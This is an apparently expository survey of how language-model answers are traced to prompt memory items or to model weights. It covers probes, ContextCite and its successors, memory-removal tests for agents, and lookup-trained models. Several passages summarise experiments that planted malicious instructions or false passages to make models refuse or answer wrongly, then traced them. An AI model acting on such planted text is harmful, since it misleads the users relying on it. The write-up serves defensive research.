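Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (*FACTUM*, 2026) tried to assess individual citations from a model's activations. They had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents, and trained classifiers to recognize citations to documents that did not support the claim. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.737. It caught about 69% of the bad citations, but only a third of its warnings were correct. The training labels came from a larger model that compared the claims with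 the documents. Someone with the documents could run that comparison directly, and would probably get better results.

### Probes for the source of an answer

Boer and colleagues trained a classifier, called a probe, to recognize the source of an answer. It takes a model's hidden states as input and outputs "prompt" or "weights", whether or not the answer has a citation.

Training it required examples in which the source of the model's answer was certain. Boer and colleagues started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and selected names from the passages. If a model could supply a name without the passage, they deleted every mention of that name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If the model couldn't, they kept the name and deleted a different one, so that a missing name would not reveal the source. The model then completed a sentence that called for the selected name. This produced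 24,336 to 27,244 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers, with most of the learned weight on the middle and upper ones. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two sources) was 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name, and already 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

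Without retraining, the probe identified the source correctly for 94% to almost 100% of the questions in two other sets: SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer, and WebQuestions, where there is no passage. A probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also have done well, so Boer and colleagues added irrelevant passages to questions that the models could answer unaided. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights.

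The probe's score fell to 0.724 when an unrelated passage contained the exact words of the answer, and a more complex version's fell to 0.541, close to chance. Some of this drop may not be error, since the model could have taken the words from the passage.

This uncertainty also affects the probe's results for questions that the model could answer from either source, because the experiment provides no independent way to establish which one it used. Replacing the fact in the passage shows what the model does when the evidence changes, but not where its original answer came from, as Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot*.

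Yu and colleagues also tested how well hidden states predict a model's choice between conflicting answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage that agreed with its own answer, then an altered version that contradicted it. The size of the change in the model's hidden states predicted which answer it would choose, with an AUROC of 0.960 on one set of questions and 0.978 on another. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two answers worked better, at 0.992 and 0.999, so the output can be enough to predict the choice when both candidate answers are known.

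Using the wrong source makes errors more likely. Boer and colleagues found up to about 70% more errors when a model followed an irrelevant passage instead of its weights, and about 30% more when it relied on its weights instead of a relevant passage. The model still made many errors when it used the right source.

If Ana's memory contained "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal", a probe could estimate whether the model had read this fact in the prompt or recalled it from its weights. But the probe would not identify which memory item the model had read. It also has no output for "neither", so it would have to attribute an invented name for Ana's dog to either the prompt or the weights.

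### Distance from a learned fact

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) try to detect answers that come from neither the prompt nor the model's weights. They distinguish conflict, in which the prompt and the weights give different answers, from hallucination, in which the model answers a question about a fact it never learned. To control what the model had learned, they invented 1,600 identifiers with five-digit codes and taught them to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by training a small set of additional weights.

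In their account, each learned fact has a region of hidden-state space that the model moves towards whenever a question calls for that fact. They call these regions attractor basins. To find the centre *m*ᵢ of a basin, they average the hidden states that several phrasings of the same question produce just before the first digit of the answer. For a new question with hidden state *h*, the margin is the distance to the nearest centre:

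margin = minᵢ ‖*h* − *m*ᵢ‖

They compared the margin with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means a confident output. The averages were:

| Question | Correct | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned identifier | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 |
| Learned identifier, new wording | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 |
| Learned identifier, conflicting code in the prompt | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 |
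| Identifier the model never learned | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 |

Liang and colleagues then set thresholds strict enough to catch all 100 hallucinated codes. The entropy threshold also rejected 99.5% of the correct answers, while the margin threshold rejected none. This makes entropy look worse than it is, because about 13% of the hallucinations had almost no entropy, and catching them all meant rejecting nearly everything. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.981 for ranking correct answers against hallucinations, compared with 1.000 for the margin.

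After training on 53 phrasings, the model ignored codes in the prompt, even for identifiers it had not learned. When the prompt contradicted a learned code, the model gave the learned first digit about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit, while entropy stayed flat throughout. After training on a single phrasing, the model never gave the learned code over the one in the prompt, so the outcome of a conflict depended on how the model had been taught the codes.

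The margin is much less useful for detecting conflict. In 96% of conflict cases, the nearest centre belonged to the identifier in the question, as it would for a correct answer. No measurement taken before the first digit had an AUROC above 0.75, because the interference builds up as the model writes the later digits.

Liang and colleagues also tested the account on ordinary knowledge. They asked the original model 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. The margin separated the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly, while entropy had an AUROC of only 0.622. However, they had calculated the centres from those same 149 correct answers, so each correct answer was close to a centre it had helped define, an advantage no wrong answer had.

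A fairer test used centres from the capitals to judge the other questions. The AUROC was 0.528 for continents and 0.171 for languages, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.858 with centres from that set's own correct answers but 0.476 with centres from the capitals. The margin also worked poorly for the invented codes when the model had learned all 1,600 from a single phrasing, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.65. How well the margin works therefore seems to depend on having centres for the right kind of fact and on how the model learned the facts.

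There is stronger evidence that output confidence misses some errors. Among Qwen2.5 models, the share of wrong trivia answers that had almost no entropy rose from 0.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 21.2% at 14 billion. In a related test on confident errors, entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, while probes of the hidden states reached 0.75.

### When a fabrication looks like recall

A false answer can come from a strong association in the weights. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together, and the same association lets it answer correctly that he studied there. By contrast, a model that fabricates a birthplace for an obscure person has little stored information about that person.

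Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output changed. With LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 wrong answers depended strongly on the name and 7,381 did not. Standard detection methods distinguished the second group from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for the first group was only 0.48 to 0.69. Some similarity between the first group and correct answers was inevitable, because the researchers had selected that group for a dependence that correct answers also show. But the same similarity appeared when they patched other parts of the model, which they had not used for the selection.

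These results suggest that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, but not whether what it recalls answers the question correctly. A probe could therefore correctly report that "Chicago" came from the model's weights, and a user who concluded that the model knew the answer would be misled.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, found a more useful signal when a passage was available. They gave four models passages with either the correct answer or a false one in its place, and used the models' activations to measure how much they relied on the passage. This measure was higher for the correct passage in 79.2% of cases on average. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct passage in only about 20%, presumably in part because ties counted as failures. The questions were about general knowledge, so the weights may have helped the models recognize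 the correct passage, but the weights could not help with Ana's address.

### What these methods require

Unlike the text of a memory item, activations can provide evidence of whether the model used the prompt at all, even when the prompt and the weights agree. They don't show whether an item is well founded, and the probe and the margin can't identify which item the model used. Each method also needs more than a copy of the memory:

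| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Read and overwrite activations | Pairs of closely matched prompts | Parts that affect citing |
| Source probe | Read hidden states | Thousands of labelled examples for each model | Prompt or weights |
| Margin | Read hidden states | Facts the model is known to answer correctly | Distance from the nearest such fact |

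Anyone with enough computing power and expertise can meet these requirements for an open model. Each model needs its own probe, and a new version of a model often needs a new one. The probe works best when the answer contains a clear name, and less well for ordinary prose.

People who use a commercial model through a website or a standard programming interface receive its text but not its hidden states, so only the company that runs the model could apply a probe and display the result beside each answer. Users could read the memory items themselves, but they would have to trust the company to report the probe's result accurately.

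## ContextCite: removing memory items to see which ones caused the answer

A probe can estimate whether a claim came from the prompt, but not which item in the prompt it came from. Removing items and checking how the answer changes can identify the item without access to the model's hidden states. This method requires many extra runs of the model, and its results are easy to misread when several items state the same fact or when the model can state it without them.

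Cohen-Wang and colleagues named this task context attribution in 2024. A context attribution method scores each source in a model's context by its importance to the model's response. They define a source as important if removing it would make the response less likely. A source can be a document, a sentence, a word or, here, one memory item.

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes each item in turn and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. This takes 101 runs for a prompt with 100 items. ContextCite removes about half of the items in each run, then works out from the results which items mattered.

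### How ContextCite calculates its scores

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Keep or drop each item at random, with a probability of ½, and record the choice as a list *v* of ones and zeros.
2. Give the model the question and the remaining items, and calculate the probability that it would write the original answer.
3. Convert this probability *p* to a logit, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat this with new random choices, 32 times or more.
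5. Find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the logits from the items present:

predicted logit = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weight *w*ᵢ is the attribution score of item *i*. It estimates how much the item's presence raises the logit of the answer.

ContextCite converts probabilities to logits because a linear formula could predict values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. A logit can be any real number. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.95 has a logit of about 3, and 0.05 has a logit of about −3.

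An ordinary linear fit can't determine more weights than it has runs, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets the weights of most unimportant items to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. If *k* of *n* items matter, the number of runs required grows roughly with *k* × log *n*, so adding irrelevant items to the prompt requires few extra runs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to find the two mainly responsible for the answer.

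To score one statement in a longer answer, ContextCite calculates the probability of that statement given the remaining memory items and everything the model wrote before it. The same runs can therefore be used to score every statement in the answer. But this method can miss an item that supports a statement through an earlier sentence. Suppose an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When the item about his birth is removed, the model can still work out the age from its previous sentence. The age may then have no high-scoring item, even though the memory supports it.

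Removing an item can also change what the others mean. If one memory item reads "Ana has a sister called Bea" and the next reads "She is a nurse", dropping the first makes "She" refer to Ana instead of Bea. Memory systems can avoid this by naming the subject in every item.

### Measuring whether the scores are right

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* items with the highest scores:

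drop = ln *p*(answer, all items) − ln *p*(answer, all items except the top *k*)

Suppose the probability of "Ana lives in Lisbon" is 0.96 with all three items in the prompt and 0.02 without item [1]. A method would have a top-1 drop of ln(0.96 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.9, if it ranked item [1] first, and a drop near zero if it ranked the item about jazz first.

The linear datamodeling score tests how good all the item scores are, including the low ones. To compute it, the tester draws new random subsets of the items and adds up the item scores in each. If the item scores are good, subsets with higher totals should also give the answer a higher probability. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the totals and the actual probabilities, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

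Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets: questions about a single Wikipedia article, questions that require combining several documents, and news summaries. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, similarity of meaning, the gradient of the answer's probability, and the model's average attention to each source. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all of them on both measures, and more runs could improve it.

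Average attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Removal tests are therefore needed to tell whether a given model's attention reliably identifies the sources of its answers.

ContextCite needs far fewer runs than leave-one-out for long documents. The Wikipedia articles had 166 sentences on average and up to 872, so leave-one-out needed hundreds of runs for some answers. A memory system that puts ten items in the prompt would need only 11 runs for leave-one-out, fewer than ContextCite's 32. For short memories, ContextCite's advantage is that it tries combinations of items.

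### Two items that state the same fact

Suppose Ana's memory contains both "Ana moved to Lisbon in 2024" and "Ana's home is in Lisbon". The logit of the answer "Lisbon" is 3 if at least one item is in the prompt and −3 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each item a score of 0, because the logit stays at 3 when only that item is removed. These scores would suggest that the model had used neither item.

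A linear fit to the four possible prompts gives each item a weight of 3, with a constant of −1.5 (ignoring LASSO's small penalty):

| Items in the prompt | Actual logit | Predicted logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 4.5 |
| Only the first | 3 | 1.5 |
| Only the second | 3 | 1.5 |
| Neither | −3 | −1.5 |

These scores at least show that both items matter, and the formula correctly predicts that removing both lowers the logit by 6. However, it predicts a drop of 3 for each removal. In fact, removing either item alone changes nothing, and then removing the other lowers the logit by 6.

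With more copies, the total is also too low. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are absent, so with *n* copies each gets a weight of 6 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹. Three copies get 1.5 each, which predicts a joint drop of 4.5 instead of 6. Five copies get 0.375 each, which predicts a joint drop of less than 2.

Chance also affects the scores when there are five copies. On average, only one in 32 random prompts leaves out all five, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs leaves them all out. The answer would then never change, and ContextCite would give all five items a score of zero.

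Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few runs and checking whether the scores predict them. This would reveal the poor fit with two copies of the same information, but with five, the held-out runs would usually also contain at least one copy, so the check would miss the problem.

Copies are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, papers and slides from a benchmark that lists the page containing each answer. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere in the document. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark points to a chart, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text on the same page and twice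 on a later page.

ContextCite was tested with 128 removals on a 4-billion-parameter text model. When the prompt contained no copy of the fact, the best-ranked block of text from the annotated source came 2.7th on average. When the prompt contained a copy, that block came 13th and scored only about a third as high. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source without copies, so ContextCite had divided the credit among them.

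In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues took questions that four models had answered correctly with everything visible, covered up evidence in the prompt, and asked again. Each prompt contained at least one other copy of the evidence besides the annotated source. When only the annotated source was covered, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when every known copy was covered. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, but the gap was large for all four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

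The remedy is to group items that state the same fact and remove each group together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out the fact in the source being tested, search for other passages that might contain it, and check each one. Covering the passages the model accepted produced 78% of the extra effect of covering every copy identified in the annotation. The search is easier in a memory of short sentences, though a model could still miss a copy that is worded differently.

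Removing the group tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but it can't identify which copy the model used. So if Ana stated one of the two Lisbon items herself and the system inferred the other, no pattern of removals would show which one caused the answer.

### Low scores for sound claims, high scores for unsound ones

A fact that the model already knows produces low scores, just as a fact with copies does. If the item "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" raises the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.99, its score is about 0.7, while the drop from 0.96 to 0.02 in the earlier example gives a score of about 7. So a low score doesn't mean that the model made the claim up.

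One of the paper's examples is ambiguous in this way. Given an article about Sir Robert Askin, an Australian politician, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that he represented the Liberal Party. The highest sentence score was 0.039. The answer may have come from training, or the article may have mentioned the Liberals so often that no single sentence was needed.

Running the model again without any items would help separate these explanations. If the answer becomes improbable, it depended on the items, and copies were hiding one another's effect. If it stays probable, the model can produce it from its weights, though possibly only as a default guess, such as "Rex" for any dog whose name it doesn't know.

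A high score can also mislead, because an item can cause a claim without supporting it. Suppose the memory contains "Ana moved from Lisbon to Porto in 2024" and the model answers that she lives in Lisbon. Without the item, the model would probably not mention Lisbon, so the item gets a high score for a claim that it contradicts. Item [1] would also score highly for the fabrication that Ana's sister is a nurse in Lisbon.

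Knowing which text caused an answer is useful for debugging, even when the text doesn't support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted text in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize them. For an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite gave the highest score not to the planted text but to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the sentence about the protester had apparently caused the refusal.

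ContextCite usually found planted text. It ranked handwritten malicious instructions first in 90% of 20 cases with Phi-3-mini, and computer-generated ones in 85% of 22 cases. With Llama-3-8B and another kind of generated attack, it ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases. In one failure, the planted instruction only made the model mention 10-ball in a description of a pool player. ContextCite was attributing the whole answer, most of which still came from the article.

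### Checking a claim against the items that caused it

A high score doesn't imply support, so the next step is to read the high-scoring items and judge whether they support the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues automated this step with Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each answer, they scored the sources with 256 runs and combined the question and answer into a single statement. They then showed the model only the top-scoring sources and asked whether it could conclude that the statement was correct. They used the probability of "yes" as a confidence value.

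On both sets of questions, these values separated right answers from wrong ones with a substantially higher AUROC than the values the same model produced when given the whole context. Answering the question again from the top-scoring sources alone also improved the answers.

The sources of a wrong answer can help to correct it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer the explanation that a model can make two kinds of mistake with a long context. It may pick the wrong sources, in which case showing it the same sources again won't help. Or it may pick the right sources but misread them because of the irrelevant text around them, in which case showing it only those sources removes the distraction.

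The verification test compared the top-scoring sources with the full context, but not with an equally short selection made by an ordinary similarity search. Such a selection might have helped almost as much, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which sources caused the answer.

### Cheaper and more accurate successors

ContextCite uses about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel. Later methods reduce the compute in different ways.

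*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out. It reuses calculations for the part of the prompt before the removed source, which in theory saves about half of the computation. It can also test whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the most important ones. The largest saving comes from using a small model, instead of the large one, to calculate how likely the large model's answer is with and without each source. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the correlation was still 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

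Together, these techniques can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring an answer takes a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT can be as accurate as ContextCite with several orders of magnitude less compute. But they measured accuracy by agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, which are near zero for both items when two items state the same fact. AttriBoT therefore has the same problem with copies, and ContextCite is rated as less accurate for avoiding it.

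A second approach is to learn which parts of a model's attention predict the effect of removal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that attention heads have different functions. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended strongly to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, which helps explain why average attention worked for one model and not another.

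Their method, AT2, gives each head a fixed coefficient:

score of a source = Σ (coefficient of head × attention from head to source)

AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as the ContextCite procedure with many removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 suits someone who has an open model and many answers to check, since for a handful of answers the training would take more computation than it saved.

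*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is designed to be accurate in long contexts. It divides the context into groups of passages, scores each group, and keeps the best *K*. It then splits each of these groups in half and repeats until it has *K* single passages. One way it scores a group is by its Shapley value, which is the average increase in the answer's probability when the group is added to the prompt, taken over many random orders of adding the groups. In the Lisbon example, whichever item is added first raises the logit by 6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 3. With five copies, each would average 1.2, and the total would still be 6.

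To test the method, they planted text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer, and measured how many of the passages that each method blamed were really planted. In one test, the planted text was a malicious instruction, inserted five times in a long document. In the other, it was five false passages added to a database. Results for one set of questions from each test were:

| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: seconds | False passages: precision | False passages: seconds |
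|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| ContextCite (500 runs) | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as one would expect with five texts that could each produce the wrong answer. ContextCite did much better but still missed more than TracLLM with a similar amount of computation. Showing the model one passage at a time and calculating the probability of the answer worked as well as TracLLM on the instructions, and nearly as well on the false passages, in about a hundredth of the time.

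The test favoured this simple method because any one of the planted texts was usually enough to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the method fails when an answer combines several items. If one item says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither item alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" likely. For a memory, one could run both tests, since neither takes much compute. Leave-one-out finds the items an answer needs, and showing items one at a time finds those that are enough on their own.

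All of these methods need the probability of a given answer, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. One version of TracLLM instead has the model write a new answer from each reduced context and measures how many words it shares with the original answer. This works with any model, but shared words are a crude measure, since "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Ana lives in Porto" share three of their four words despite naming different cities.

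Two methods from 2025 take related approaches. *Attributing Response to Context* removes one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's whole distribution of possible responses shifts, without fitting a formula. *AttnTrace* uses attention weights and reports better results than earlier methods for tracing an output to its context.

### Removing items from an agent's memory

Researchers have begun to apply removal tests to agents, whose output is often an action. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They ran the agent twice from exactly the same state, with and without a particular memory item in the prompt, and compared what it did next. Removing an item may change nothing if another memory duplicates it, so they tested each item alongside different selections of other memories, from none to nearly as many as would fit.

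In 86.9% of 1,041 such comparisons, the item made no measurable difference to the agent's behaviour. The average benefit was 0.176 after something had gone wrong and 0.029 otherwise. An item's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its effect (−0.011). So a search retrieving an item, or even ranking it first, is poor evidence that the agent used it.

Guo and colleagues then trained a small program to predict an item's effect from features such as its age, its type and its overlap with the other items in the prompt. With room for 500 tokens of memory, an agent that chose items this way completed 86.6% of tasks, compared with 65.7% for an agent that used keyword search. Because the program only predicts effects, one would still have to run the comparison to find out whether a particular item affected a particular action.

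*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for memories that cause wrong answers. It proves that if two interchangeable memories each do the same harm, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value assigns half of the harm to each. This is the Lisbon example with harm in place of support. The system estimates Shapley values from random orders of the retrieved items, then tries removing the most harmful item, the two most harmful, and so on, to find the smallest removal that gives the best result. It hides these items for the current question only, since an item that misleads the agent on one question may help on another.

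The system also keeps the retrieved items fixed during the test. If it searched again after each removal, another item could replace the missing one, and the test would measure the effect of replacing an item rather than removing it.

Yang and colleagues planted harmful items in memories from ten long dialogues. MeClear found 85.9% of them and restored the correct result in 82.3% of cases, 25.5 percentage points more than leave-one-out. Each trial requires an evaluator that can determine whether the agent's answer is right. The system could use this method on Ana's memory to find the items that caused an answer she had already reported as wrong, but it could not detect the error on its own.

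## Limited Memory Language Models: moving facts out of the weights so that missing ones show

Removing an item from the prompt reveals little if the model can produce the same fact from its weights. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs) to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. If this training worked perfectly, the model would have to look up even the capital of Portugal, and a failed lookup would mean it had no grounds for an answer.

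### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues store each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. They prepared the training text in three steps:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of passages and inserted a lookup before each value.
2. A smaller model, trained briefly on these passages, scored how predictable each lookup was from the text before it, and the researchers discarded the least predictable 10%. GPT-4o could see whole passages, so some of its lookups relied on text that a model writing from left to right would not have seen yet.
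3. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from the remaining examples and annotated the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

The annotations contained 54.6 million triples, which became the database. In the training text, the sentence about Napoleon's birth now read:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The date appears once as the value that the database returns and once as part of the original sentence. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make every token more probable given the tokens before it. Zhao and colleagues exclude the returned value with a mask *m*:

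L(θ) = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | all tokens before *x*ₜ; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The mask *m*ₜ is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else.

Suppose the model gives the returned date a probability of 0.01. In ordinary training, this would add −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, and the model could reduce that only by memorizing the date. With the mask, the returned date adds nothing to the loss. The date in the original sentence still counts toward the loss, but the model can copy it from the returned date, which comes earlier in the text. Training therefore mostly teaches the model when to look up a birth date, how to word the query and how to copy the result. The mask removes most of the pressure to memorize the date, but the model could still memorize it.

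When asked when Napoleon was born, the trained model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a database query, which consists of an opening marker, the entity (Napoleon), the relation (birth date) and a marker that requests the value. A program looks up the date and inserts it into the output, and the model then writes the date itself. The model therefore receives the value before it makes the claim, whereas a citation usually follows its claim and can be chosen afterwards. A log of the full output shows the query, the value and the claim together.

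### What the models gained

Zhao and colleagues trained four models with 124 to 382 million parameters, including two with a LLaMA2-style design (176 and 382 million). For comparison, they trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text without lookups.

The first test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The ordinary models scored between 7.7 and 14.1 on new Wikipedia passages, and the LMLMs averaged 1.98 points lower when they wrote their own queries. However, the test forced a lookup wherever the annotated text had one, so it doesn't show whether the models would query at the right points on their own.

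They then tested factual accuracy in three ways. FactScore splits generated biographies into single claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the last word or words of a factual sentence, and in PopQA it answers questions about rarely discussed entities.

| Model | FactScore (%) | T-REx (%) | PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
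| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The LMLM came close to LLaMA2-7B, a model about 18 times its size, on two tests and far surpassed it on the third, but LLaMA2-7B had no database. A fairer comparison is with a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model that was given relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt. GPT-2 scored 20.1% on FactScore and 37.5% on PopQA, while an LMLM of the same size scored 23.9% and 52.0%. GPT-2 did better on T-REx, with 75.8% against the LMLM's 58.7%, probably because the test sentences come from Wikipedia.

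Even with the database, about two thirds of the claims in the 382-million-parameter LMLM's biographies had no support. Because of the lookups, training also took about 1.7 times as much computation, and writing each token took more than twice as long.

### Deleting a fact

If a fact is stored only in the database, deleting its entry should remove the fact from the system. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained models on the set with lookups, then deleted the database entries for 5% of it. They used a statistical test to compare each model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the deleted part. A *p*-value above 0.05 means that the test detected no significant difference between the two.

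The *p*-value was 0.70 for the 382-million-parameter LMLM and 0.31 for a version of Llama-3.2-1B adapted to use lookups. Neither model needed further training, and deleting the entries didn't make them worse at other questions. NPO, a method that removes facts by changing the weights, also passed, with a *p*-value of 0.14, but it lowered the model's general usefulness score from 0.60 to 0.45.

This is good evidence that the weights didn't hold the invented facts. A second measurement, taken during training on TOFU, also supports this. An ordinary model quickly learned to predict the returned values, but they stayed unpredictable to the LMLM.

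Conditions were close to ideal, though, because GPT-4o had annotated the whole set and the authors it describes appear in no other text. A real person's birth date may appear in hundreds of documents, and every mention that the annotator misses trains the weights in the ordinary way. In *Co-LMLM*, a follow-up from the same group, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked a newer annotator and found that it had missed 19 of 723 facts (2.6%). At that rate, a fact with 100 mentions would stay unmasked in two or three of them.

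A model can also pass the test without answering "I don't know." The test compares it with a model that was never trained on facts about the author, and that model may well make up an answer. A deletion can therefore meet the standard fully even if the model now fabricates an answer to a question it used to get right.

Deleting an entry can still help locate a single fact. If the answer stays the same, the log of lookups shows whether another entry supplied the value, so this test is easier to interpret than removing a sentence from an ordinary prompt.

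### How much stays in the weights

Zhao and colleagues also switched the database off, which forced the LMLMs to rely on their weights:

| Model | FactScore, ordinary | FactScore, LMLM without database | T-REx, ordinary | T-REx, LMLM without database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10.7 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-style, 176 million | 10.1 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 36.4 |
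| LLaMA2-style, 382 million | 14.0 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 38.5 |

They conclude that an LMLM retrieves its factual answers rather than memorizing them. All the LMLMs scored much lower without the database than with it, but this only shows that the database contributes. To find out what the weights hold, we have to compare the LMLMs without the database to the ordinary models. On T-REx, the LMLMs scored 8.5 to 13.5 points lower, so the masked training kept some facts out of the weights. On FactScore, two of the four LMLMs scored higher than their ordinary counterparts, and the two groups' averages were nearly identical (12.4% and 12.3%).

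Some of these correct answers may be guesses. In one T-REx item, the model has to complete "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" with a word such as "actor", which it could get right without knowing anything about him. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights and that a model needs some to write useful queries.

Feldman and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on 90 billion tokens of web text. Without its database, their 360-million-parameter model answered 9.2% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary model, but scored higher on FactScore, 16.2% to 11.9%.

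Moving only some facts to the database gives much of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ranked facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict them and moved the highest-ranked ones first. With the 176-million-parameter model, FactScore rose from 10.1% with no facts moved to 26.1% with half of them moved and 30.6% with all of them moved. But partial offloading is a poor compromise for checking answers, because a fact missing from the database may still be stored in the model's weights.

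Masking can't remove facts that a model has already learned. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) used a similar mask to fine-tune existing Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. With the database, the largest model answered 80.6% of the PopQA questions. When every lookup failed, it answered 27.2%, almost the same as the original model's 27.3%.

Facts left in the weights matter less if the model reliably follows the database instead. Crespin and colleagues tested this by giving each of 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get the population and area of London. Their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model gave the altered value in 96.1% of cases overall and 95.6% for the most popular entities. The original model, with the altered facts in its prompt, did so in 87.3% and 77.8% of cases, respectively. The fine-tuned model had therefore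 learned to follow the database even where its weights probably held a different answer.

### When a missing fact doesn't show

Zhao and colleagues write that attempts to reach knowledge outside the database "trigger detectable lookup failures". This exposes a fabrication only if the model queries the database for the missing fact and the search returns nothing. They report no test of how often both happen.

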